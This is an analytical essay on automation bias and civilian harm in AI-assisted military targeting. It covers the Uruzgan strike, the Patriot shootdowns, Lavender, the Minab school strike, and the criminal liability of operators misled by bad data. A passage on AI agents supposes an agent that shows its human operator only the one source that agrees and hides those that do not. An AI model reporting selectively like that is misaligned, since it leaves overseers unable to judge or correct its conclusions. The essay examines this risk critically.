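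The figure is low because fighters are rare in the town. If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, about 95% of those flagged by the same program, with the same error rates, would be fighters. Users who have seen a classifier do well in an exercise with many mock fighters may therefore trust its flags far too much in a town. Its makers could truthfully advertise that it finds 90% of fighters, and an operator might wrongly take this to mean that a flagged person has a 90% chance of being a fighter.

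An operator who sees only the label cannot correct it. The 9 fighters and 50 civilians appear on the screen as 59 identical boxes. Approving every strike would kill them all. Approving a third of the strikes would kill, on average, 3 fighters and about 17 civilians, so the proportion does not improve. Even an operator without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would have no other information to check the label against.

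To do better, the operator needs independent evidence, whose errors have different causes from the classifier's. For example, an informant who knows the families in the town might have the same error rates as the classifier but make mistakes about different people.

| Evidence against a person | Fighters selected | Others selected | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
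| Label and an independent second source | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Label and a second source that repeats its errors | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Label alone, if half the population are fighters | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The independent source raises the share of fighters from 15% to 77%. If the second source is an analyst who looks at the same blurred video and makes the same mistakes, the share stays at 15%, even though two sources seem to agree.

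Evidence also proves little unless it is much more common among fighters than among others. If 60% of fighters in the area carry rifles and 40% of the others do too, seeing a rifle raises the probability that a flagged person is a fighter only from 15% to about 21%. Some of the most useful evidence suggests that a person is not a fighter. In the World Central Kitchen case, the approved movement plan could have corrected the brigade's understanding of the convoy without any change to the video.

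The rule that people count as civilians in case of doubt sets no percentage, and neither does American doctrine, which requires "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. A 15% probability that the target is a fighter meets neither test. At 77%, nearly one in four of the people attacked would still be civilians, which is hard to call certainty. An operator who sees only the label "fighter" cannot tell which probability applies, so much of the duty to verify falls on whoever decides what else the operator sees.

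### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. US general Timothy McHale led the investigation. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 dead. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the events from the investigation file in two essays published by Geographical Imaginations, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

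Twelve American special forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers had landed before dawn at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. The crew of the gunship protecting them then spotted vehicles with their headlights on, 5 or 6 km away. The gunship's infrared sensors showed trucks full of "hot spots" but could not show whether these were men, women or children, so its commander asked for a closer look from a Predator drone, whose crew was in Nevada.

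The captain who had to decide whether to attack at Khod never saw the drone's video. His team had chosen not to bring a portable receiver, and the drone crew did not know the team had none. In Florida, analysts known as screeners watched the feed and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew read the chat, and the pilot radioed the captain's air controller with what he thought relevant. The controller then told the captain in a few sentences.

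The picture was poor and sometimes froze. According to a note in Geographical Imaginations, the link carried 1 to 3 Mbit/s. The image was good enough to follow cars and to pick out a person standing apart from a group, but not to follow one person within a group or to tell men from women. An observer in the Nevada control station compared the view to looking through a soda straw. While the vehicles were moving, the frame mostly showed the front pick-up and part of the second car. The people visible in the back of the pick-up were all male, and the women and children were in the other two vehicles.

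The crew searched hard for weapons. The pilot later said that they had seen long, cylindrical objects about 200 times. McHale's report counted only three positive identifications of a weapon in more than three and a half hours. Even those proved little because, as the officer in charge of the screeners pointed out, any large group of men in Afghanistan would have weapons.

Reports of children became less definite as they passed along the chain. At 05:36 the screeners reported at least one child near one of the cars, and at 05:38 they reported two. The crew did not believe them, and the pilot told the air controller about "two possible children". At about 07:30 the pilot reported 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The sensor operator, without asking the screeners, suggested the children were about 12, and the pilot radioed that they were in their early teens. The screeners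 agreed and then revised their count to a single adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Shortly before 07:00 two American fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The air controller wondered aloud whether they were trying to outflank his team or to avoid it. The screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking anyone. According to Geographical Imaginations, nobody passed this assessment on to the controller. One of McHale's officers put the vehicles about 5.5 km from Khod when the gunship's crew first saw them and 15 km away when the helicopters hit them.

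An Air Force review found that the strongest factor in the captain's decision was how well the intercepted radio messages seemed to match the vehicles' movements. The messages were a separate source from the video and looked like independent evidence, but the team could not tell where they came from. Fighters gathering around Khod would have sent much the same messages whoever was in the vehicles, so the match was weak evidence of who the passengers were.

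At the special forces' operations centre in Kandahar, a military lawyer looked at the same feed shortly after 08:00. He also had the screeners' messages and asked for the distance to be measured. He saw no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent. He reasoned that if the screeners could make out a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. His answers were less consistent when investigators asked him whether the vehicles had been an imminent threat. The officers around him agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, ideally without firing. The captain knew none of this. He said he had reported his plan to attack, but the transcripts that investigators received ended at 06:50.

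The helicopters fired missiles and rockets at about 08:45. Their crews stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that it had ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the captain evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The American commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

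A sharper camera with a wider view might have revealed the women and children, but it would not have conveyed the screeners' conclusion that the vehicles were leaving. That conclusion was already in the chat room and was lost as information passed from one person to the next. The captain who sent the helicopters had the least direct view, and the person with the best legal analysis had no say over sending them. An inquiry into what "the operator" knew would therefore have to examine the pilot, the controller and the captain separately, because each knew different things.

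### Remote crews and people on the spot

Defenders of remote weapons reply that the operator only needs a better view than the pilot or soldier who would otherwise decide. The operator often has one. Senior officers say drones have vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. Stroh also sees the potentially more precise choice of targets as an improvement on the high-altitude bombing of Kosovo in 1999.

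The Uruzgan attack partly supports them. At 05:14 the gunship's crew told the controller they were ready for a fire mission, but 20 minutes later they had to leave because they were low on fuel. The fighter jets flew so fast that their pilots depended entirely on sensors to find a target. The Predator watched for more than three hours and had enough fuel to stay until the afternoon. Its video also allowed a lawyer in another province to examine the target before the attack, which would have been impossible if only a pilot had seen it.

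Watching for longer helps only if it brings new evidence. Three hours of blurred video through the same narrow frame leave the same gaps, and a second analyst with the same pictures repeats the first one's mistakes. The helicopter crews, who were much closer, noticed the clothing during the attack. A sergeant from the team at Khod watched the recording afterwards. He thought the men observers had taken for sentries might just have been urinating, and said such video needs a viewer who knows the culture.

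The German experts pointed out in 2008 that soldiers on the ground can also stop a car and check who is inside. Petermann and Grünwald record the further objection that a remote operator does not perceive the scene directly through the senses.

But soldiers on the ground may be frightened, and fear affects what they take for a threat. An ambush had wounded five of the captain's men on an earlier mission. At 05:12, three minutes after the drone crew found the first vehicle, his air controller radioed that they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them. The crew in Nevada were far away and in no danger, which should have made them calmer, yet they talked eagerly about the coming strike. The team at Khod was not really "on the spot" either, since it was kilometres away and could not see the vehicles. A checkpoint on the road would have been a better comparison, and the plan to use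 helicopters to stop and search the vehicles would have been close to that.

The law usually expects more precautions from a remote crew than from a pilot with seconds to decide, because more are feasible for people with hours to watch, a chat room full of analysts and no danger to their own lives. At Uruzgan it was feasible for the remote pilot to tell the captain that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving, because the pilot had a working radio and more than an hour to do so.

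## How operators decide on what they are shown

The captain at Uruzgan could have held the helicopters back. An operator who approves software recommendations usually has the same formal power to refuse, and the argument for human decision authority assumes that operators will use it when something is wrong. But even operators who take the job seriously can start to approve recommendations routinely.

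### How approval becomes routine

Automation bias takes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Even a diligent operator can make either error. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that software sends an operator 120 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the operator has to call up older images and ask another unit, there is time to check only 32 targets. The operator must approve or refuse the other 88 unchecked. Refusing them all would cut the unit's output by nearly three quarters. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, approving all 88 would let through about nine mistakes.

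Experience also makes the operator more likely to approve. Nine checks out of ten confirm the software, so checking looks like wasted time, and the operator seldom learns afterwards who was in the building. The operator needs a reason for refusing that a superior will accept, but can cite the software as the reason for approving. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes that better software makes, even though it makes fewer.

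More information does not necessarily help, because an operator with four minutes per target may rely on the software's summary when there is too much raw material to take in. Fatigue makes this worse. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that even drone crews far from the fighting suffer exhaustion and cognitive overload, which slow their reactions and lead to wrong decisions. Rest and extra time do not help, however, if the label on the screen is the only evidence available.

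### Experiments with lay volunteers

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine when they are unsure. Their volunteers, who were not recruited as soldiers, played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but the volunteers did not know that its opinions were random.

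| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Acted against the first answer, on firing or withdrawing, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

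After a disagreement with the robot, the online group's final answers were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance mattered little. Even a version that showed its assessment in a text box, much like a label on an operator's screen, led people to change their answers 65.1% of the time. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement carried no information.

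The volunteers had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their own memory, and nobody told them whether they had been right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. In the online experiment they rated its ability at the task above their own, and following it would have been sensible if that had been true. Their mistake was to believe it without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real targeting, and no army would field software that guesses at random, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often operators err in war. But the results suggest that a person in doubt will defer to a machine of unknown quality even when lives are said to be at stake.

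Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right.

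Volunteers switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, which should have been about half, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiments. If hardly anyone switched after an agreement, they switched in somewhat under half of the disagreements. People with the least background in AI switched on an AI's advice about 20% of the time, those with a little more 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners who know enough to trust the technology but too little to see its limits.

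People also switched more in the harder rounds. So operators are likely to rely on software most when the picture is poor, which may be when the software is least reliable. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the American target-recognition software Maven was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since.

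### Cadets and calibrated trust

The evidence on soldiers is thinner and somewhat more encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets did so 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

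The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. The civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. An operator ought to do as the cadets did and weigh a recommendation by the evidence that the system works.

Military education may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot establish this. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, fewer than half of those invited completed it, and a person's background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The survey was also a 12-minute questionnaire, so it did not test how a crew decides at the end of a night shift.

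Kahn and colleagues report a second result, that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that distrust of algorithms is more common than excessive trust. This figure probably overstates distrust, since it seems to count every round in which someone kept the first answer after correct advice, even if that answer already matched the advice. (The cadets had only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis covers 516.)

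People may be warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often wrote that a computer could not understand right and wrong, and none wrote of following it blindly. Targeting software rarely prompts this kind of doubt because its output, such as a label marking a building as a military site, looks like a fact.

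### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight matched the stored criteria. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed a missile was diving at their own radar and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board.

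A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct access to the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

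The missing transponder reply must have looked like independent confirmation that the computer was right. It was weak evidence, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also sends no reply, and nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Iraq's air force never took off, while the coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties. But unlike most remote operators, the crew could have been killed if they had waited and the missile had been real, which gave them another reason to trust the computer.

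On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, apparently as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this was enough to make it fire. The officer's order was a human decision, but hardly a decision to shoot at that target.

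Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. In their account, an error in an automated aid set off the cascade, and an established habit of relying on automatic settings made it easier. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, also faulted the training. He thought drills had taught crews to operate the system but not to supervise it, which takes enough expertise to notice when the computer is wrong.

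### Lavender

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because the supposed missile was so fast. In Gaza, according to reports that the Israeli military disputes, reviewers spent even less time on each person, though there was no need to attack at once. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The officers said that software called Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

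By this account, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90% correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the underlying data for each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed only his approval. Officers mainly checked whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women members.

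At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong. Abraham's sources said the software confused militants with police officers, relatives, people with the same name and people using a militant's old phone. Most of these people would also be men, so the check described would have caught few of the errors, even if reviewers did it perfectly.

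The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

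Outsiders cannot settle this without the records of individual reviews. The accounts also differ on where the mistake was made. If officers approved names without checking them, against orders, automation bias is a fair description. If commanders had decided that a 90% accurate list was good enough, the officers were carrying out a policy, and the commanders had made the decision that mattered before any officer saw a name. Kahn and colleagues also draw this distinction, attributing the bad result to the organisation and not to the operator's psychology when standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

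### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). It was the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). Officials told reporters that American investigators had found the United States responsible, though by September the military had not officially acknowledged it.

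In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) recounts that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. That is one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to check each one. A hundred teams working around the clock could have given each target 2.4 hours, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The number of reviewers matters as much as the pace, because a smaller staff is less likely to include someone who remembers that a building has changed. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

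Records still listed the Minab site as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that public information showed a school there, and that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

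Accounts differ on what part the AI played. Erfan's article relies on a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Officials had earlier told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the error was a common human one, unlikely to have been caused by new technology. These explanations are compatible, since people let the record go out of date and a fast process with few reviewers then led to a strike based on it. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, the strike satisfied the principle of human decision authority.

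An older case came to light in 2026. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the people inside as three farm workers on their way home, two of whom died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. By Shabibi's account, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that was not evidence that the people in it were fighters. Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm there. The number of strikes Maven assisted is secret, so nobody outside the military can measure whether it increased or reduced civilian harm.

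### Unaided errors and useful checks

People make the same kind of mistake without software. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he had radio intercepts, sniper reports and confirmation from his machine-gun team. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he writes that "every input I had pointed in the same direction". He authorised fire on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped, but he still wants a human to decide.

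Operators can also err by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The ship's recorded data showed at least that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. A rule that operators should simply distrust software would have made this mistake more likely.

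Checks seem to help when they force people to think before accepting an answer, or bring in evidence from elsewhere. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt, because most of their volunteers gave way to the robot even though they had already chosen an answer before it spoke. Deliberation works better when people have something to weigh. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while independent verification of the output reduces it.

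After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target records with public maps and sending anomalies to a human reviewer. Such a check could well have flagged the school, because public maps are not copied from military target databases. A second program that read the same outdated record would have repeated the error.

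### When software gathers the evidence

So far the software has labelled, ranked or retrieved things, and the operator could in principle look at what lay behind the result. AI agents change that. They combine a large language model with memory and tools such as databases and sensor controls. An agent breaks an instruction into steps, carries them out, examines the results and continues until it has met its goal. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense announced plans to develop agents for battle management and decision support, through to the execution of strikes. It is unclear how far armies already use them for targeting.

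The philosopher Jovana Davidovic gives the example of a commander who thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an AI agent to find out which. The agent might find a patch of blue on three cameras that matches the hostage's clothing, and report a probability with its reasons. To do this, it has chosen which cameras to use, what counts as a match and when it has enough evidence to stop. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic argues that these choices largely determine why one target is hit and another is not, so if an agent makes them, human judgement no longer explains the outcome, even if a person approves it at the end.

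An invented example shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. In the town described earlier, where few people are fighters, a software label plus one independent source produced a group of whom 77% were fighters. Suppose that an agent with orders to confirm each labelled target instead consults ten such sources and shows the operator one that agrees. Each source wrongly confirms 5% of civilians, so the chance that at least one of the ten wrongly confirms a given civilian is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Some 20 of the 50 wrongly labelled civilians would pass, together with all 9 fighters, and the share of fighters would drop to 31%. In both cases the operator would see a label and a source that supports it. To tell the two cases apart, the operator would also need to see the sources that did not agree.

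Davidovic argues that human judgement during building and testing is not enough, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and adapts to what it remembers can end up too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. She also doubts that a human supervisor could follow the agent's many steps in real time without another AI to summarise them, and the supervisor would then depend on that AI's interpretation.

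Commanders have always relied on staff to gather and interpret evidence, so her argument may seem to apply equally to human staff. The captain at Uruzgan saw none of the video himself. But his intermediaries were people who could object and who were answerable for what they passed on. Investigators could establish that the screeners had thought the vehicles were leaving, and could ask the pilot why the captain was never told. If an agent leaves the same observation out of its summary, a log may reveal the omission afterwards, but no person will have known about it at the time of the strike.

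## Criminal liability of an operator misled by the data

An operator who trusts a wrong label or an incomplete summary may kill people whom nobody meant to harm. To convict that operator of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors must prove that the operator directed an attack at certain people, that those people were civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the operator had a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Bad data seldom changes the first two facts, but it bears on the third because it affects what the operator believes.

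### The attack and its victims

Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I lists it among the "grave breaches" that states must prosecute, and the Rome Statute of 1998 lists it among the war crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that the Protocol requires the attack to cause death or serious injury, whereas under the Rome Statute directing the attack is enough. An operator who knowingly fires at civilians therefore commits the crime under the Rome Statute even if the missile fails to explode.

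The difference also affects an operator who fires in good faith, then realises that the people in the car are civilians and does not steer the missile away. According to *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022), a failure to act apparently counts as committing a crime only where the crime requires a result, as it does under the Protocol. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so the ICC might have no basis for convicting this operator.

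A victim's civilian status does not depend on what the operator saw. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general whose troops sniped at and shelled the people of Sarajevo for almost two years. The judges treated clothing, activity, age and sex as evidence of a person's status, and held that the presence of some fighters does not change a population's civilian character. A farmer whom the software labels as a fighter is still a civilian. The operator's false belief is relevant only when the court considers mens rea.

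### Wilfulness, knowledge and recklessness

Article 85 applies to attackers who act "wilfully". Following the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, the trial judges in the Galić case held that this covers attackers who want to hit civilians and reckless attackers, who are not certain they will hit civilians but accept that they may. It does not cover negligent attackers, who act without thinking about the consequences. The appeal judges later confirmed this reading in a ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international criminal law.

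The judgment is less clear about what the attacker must know. The judges wrote that the prosecution must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. "Should have been aware" is normally the language of negligence, which they had just excluded. The ICTY's own summary of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), mentions only awareness. Where the victims' status was in doubt, both the judgment and the summary require the prosecution to prove that a reasonable person could not have taken them for combatants. The judges developed this test in a case about a long campaign against a city, so it is hard to say how they would have applied it to a single mistaken strike by an operator at a screen.

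The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for criminal liability unless another provision sets a different standard. Under Article 30, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, a person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A person knows of a circumstance if he or she is aware that it exists. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability only if it negates the mental element of the crime, but the mistake does not have to be reasonable. If the operator sincerely believed that the passengers of a car were fighters, the prosecution cannot prove that he or she knew they were civilians.

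ICC judges confirmed that such knowledge is required in the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. According to the passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the attacker must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack and been aware that they were civilians. Judges may infer this intention from circumstances such as the weapons used and the number of victims.

Porro (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, describes how the court has changed its position on how certain a person must be that a consequence will follow. In 2007 pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, accepted *dolus eventualis*, a concept close to recklessness, in which a person foresees a risk and accepts it. They would infer acceptance from the decision to go ahead if the risk was substantial, but required the person to have clearly accepted the risk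 if it was low. Other judges rejected this approach in 2009, and in 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case set the standard at "virtual certainty". Some scholars still argue that the word "intentionally" in the Statute's list of war crimes has its own, wider meaning.

When bad data misleads an operator, criminal liability often depends on how the law treats recklessness. Misled operators rarely want to kill civilians or feel virtually certain that they will, and mere carelessness is not a war crime under either the Protocol or the Rome Statute. But people who work from blurred video and unreliable labels are often in doubt. An operator who fires despite serious doubt may be guilty under the Protocol, as the ICTY read it, but not under the Rome Statute.

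The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, so for their forces much depends on customary law. After the American attack on the Kunduz hospital, Human Rights Watch wrote to the US defence secretary that people who commit serious violations "intentionally or recklessly" are responsible for war crimes. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, took up this assertion in *Recklessness and War Crimes* (2019). His *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) treats the question as unsettled and points out that states create custom and tribunal rulings are only a subsidiary source of it. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds significant evidence in existing law that certain "mistakes" are criminal. The ICTY was interpreting a word that states had put into the Protocol, so its reading carries some weight, though less against a state that never accepted the Protocol.

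A recklessness standard must also specify which risk counts. Commanders who expect an attack on a lawful target to kill some bystanders knowingly risk civilian deaths, and the proportionality rule sometimes allows this. The American law professor Jens David Ohlin has warned that if accepting such a risk counted as intentionally attacking civilians, the law would no longer distinguish targeting civilians from harming them incidentally. A court could avoid this by asking only whether the operator accepted a risk that the person targeted was a civilian. Aiming at a man while accepting that he may well be a farmer would then be reckless, but aiming at a known fighter while foreseeing danger to the farmer next door would remain a question of proportionality.

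### The Rendulic rule

In autumn 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through Finnmark, in northern Norway, and had his troops destroy the houses and evacuate the population. He believed that Soviet forces were close behind. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge. It found that the destruction had not been necessary, but it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Lawyers call this standard the Rendulic rule.

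Several states made similar declarations when they joined the Protocol. Germany's declaration, which the ICTY quoted in its summary of the Galić case, calls for a decision to be judged on "all information available" at the relevant time and not with hindsight. Britain's refers to the decision-maker's assessment of information "reasonably available" from all sources. Information can be available to operators who never looked at it. The Galić judges tested proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after "making reasonable use" of the available information. So the rule protects an operator who made a faulty judgement, but gives little help to one who ignored information on a second screen.

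An operator who made an unreasonable mistake may have broken the law of war without committing a war crime. Heller, who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, gives the example of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he genuinely believes they are Taliban fighters. In Heller's view, the operator is not guilty even if his belief was grossly negligent. This view fits the Rome Statute better than it fits the Galić judges' test of what a reasonable person could have believed. An absurd belief would still weaken the operator's defence in either court, since judges may doubt that he sincerely held it.

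### Four operators

Suppose four operators each approve a strike on a minibus, and everyone inside turns out to be a civilian. None of the operators wanted to kill civilians. The table shows each operator's likely criminal liability, based on how the ICTY interpreted "wilfully" and how the ICC now applies the Rome Statute.

| Operator | Duty to verify the target | Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
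| Saw a false picture without warning | Fulfilled, if the operator made the feasible checks | No crime | No crime |
| Knew that the picture was poor | Probably breached | Crime, if the operator accepted that the passengers might be civilians | Probably no crime |
| Could have waited for more data | Breached, if waiting was feasible | No crime, if merely careless | No crime |
| Approved without looking | Breached | Disputed | Probably no crime |

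Suppose an operator attacks a civilian bus after the system shows an old recording as live video. Nothing on the screen reveals the recording's age, and the other feasible checks also point to a military vehicle. Few lawyers would hold this operator criminally liable, but whoever supplied the video might be. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through somebody who is not criminally responsible. An officer who deliberately passed off the bus as a military target could therefore be guilty of the attack that the operator carried out innocently. A supplier who was only careless may lack the required mens rea. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the responsibility gap as also arising when a human relies on an algorithm, because no human then has the mens rea for the crime.

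In the invented town used earlier, only 15% of the people whom the software labelled as fighters were fighters. An operator who knows this figure and fires on the label alone runs a substantial risk of killing a civilian, and the ICC judges of 2007 would probably have inferred that he or she accepted that risk. With an independent second source, the share of fighters rose to 77%. The remaining risk is harder to classify. An operator who thinks that the passengers are probably fighters, and does not care much if they are not, is reckless in the ICTY's sense, but one who weighs the same evidence and sincerely concludes that they are fighters is not. A prosecutor would need chat logs or voice recordings to tell the two apart.

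The ICC would probably acquit an operator who only suspected that the target was a civilian, because suspicion is not knowledge. A prosecutor might argue that an operator in doubt already knows enough, since the law presumes people to be civilians in case of doubt. But that presumption governs how attackers must act, and the judges in Galić still required proof of the attacker's state of mind.

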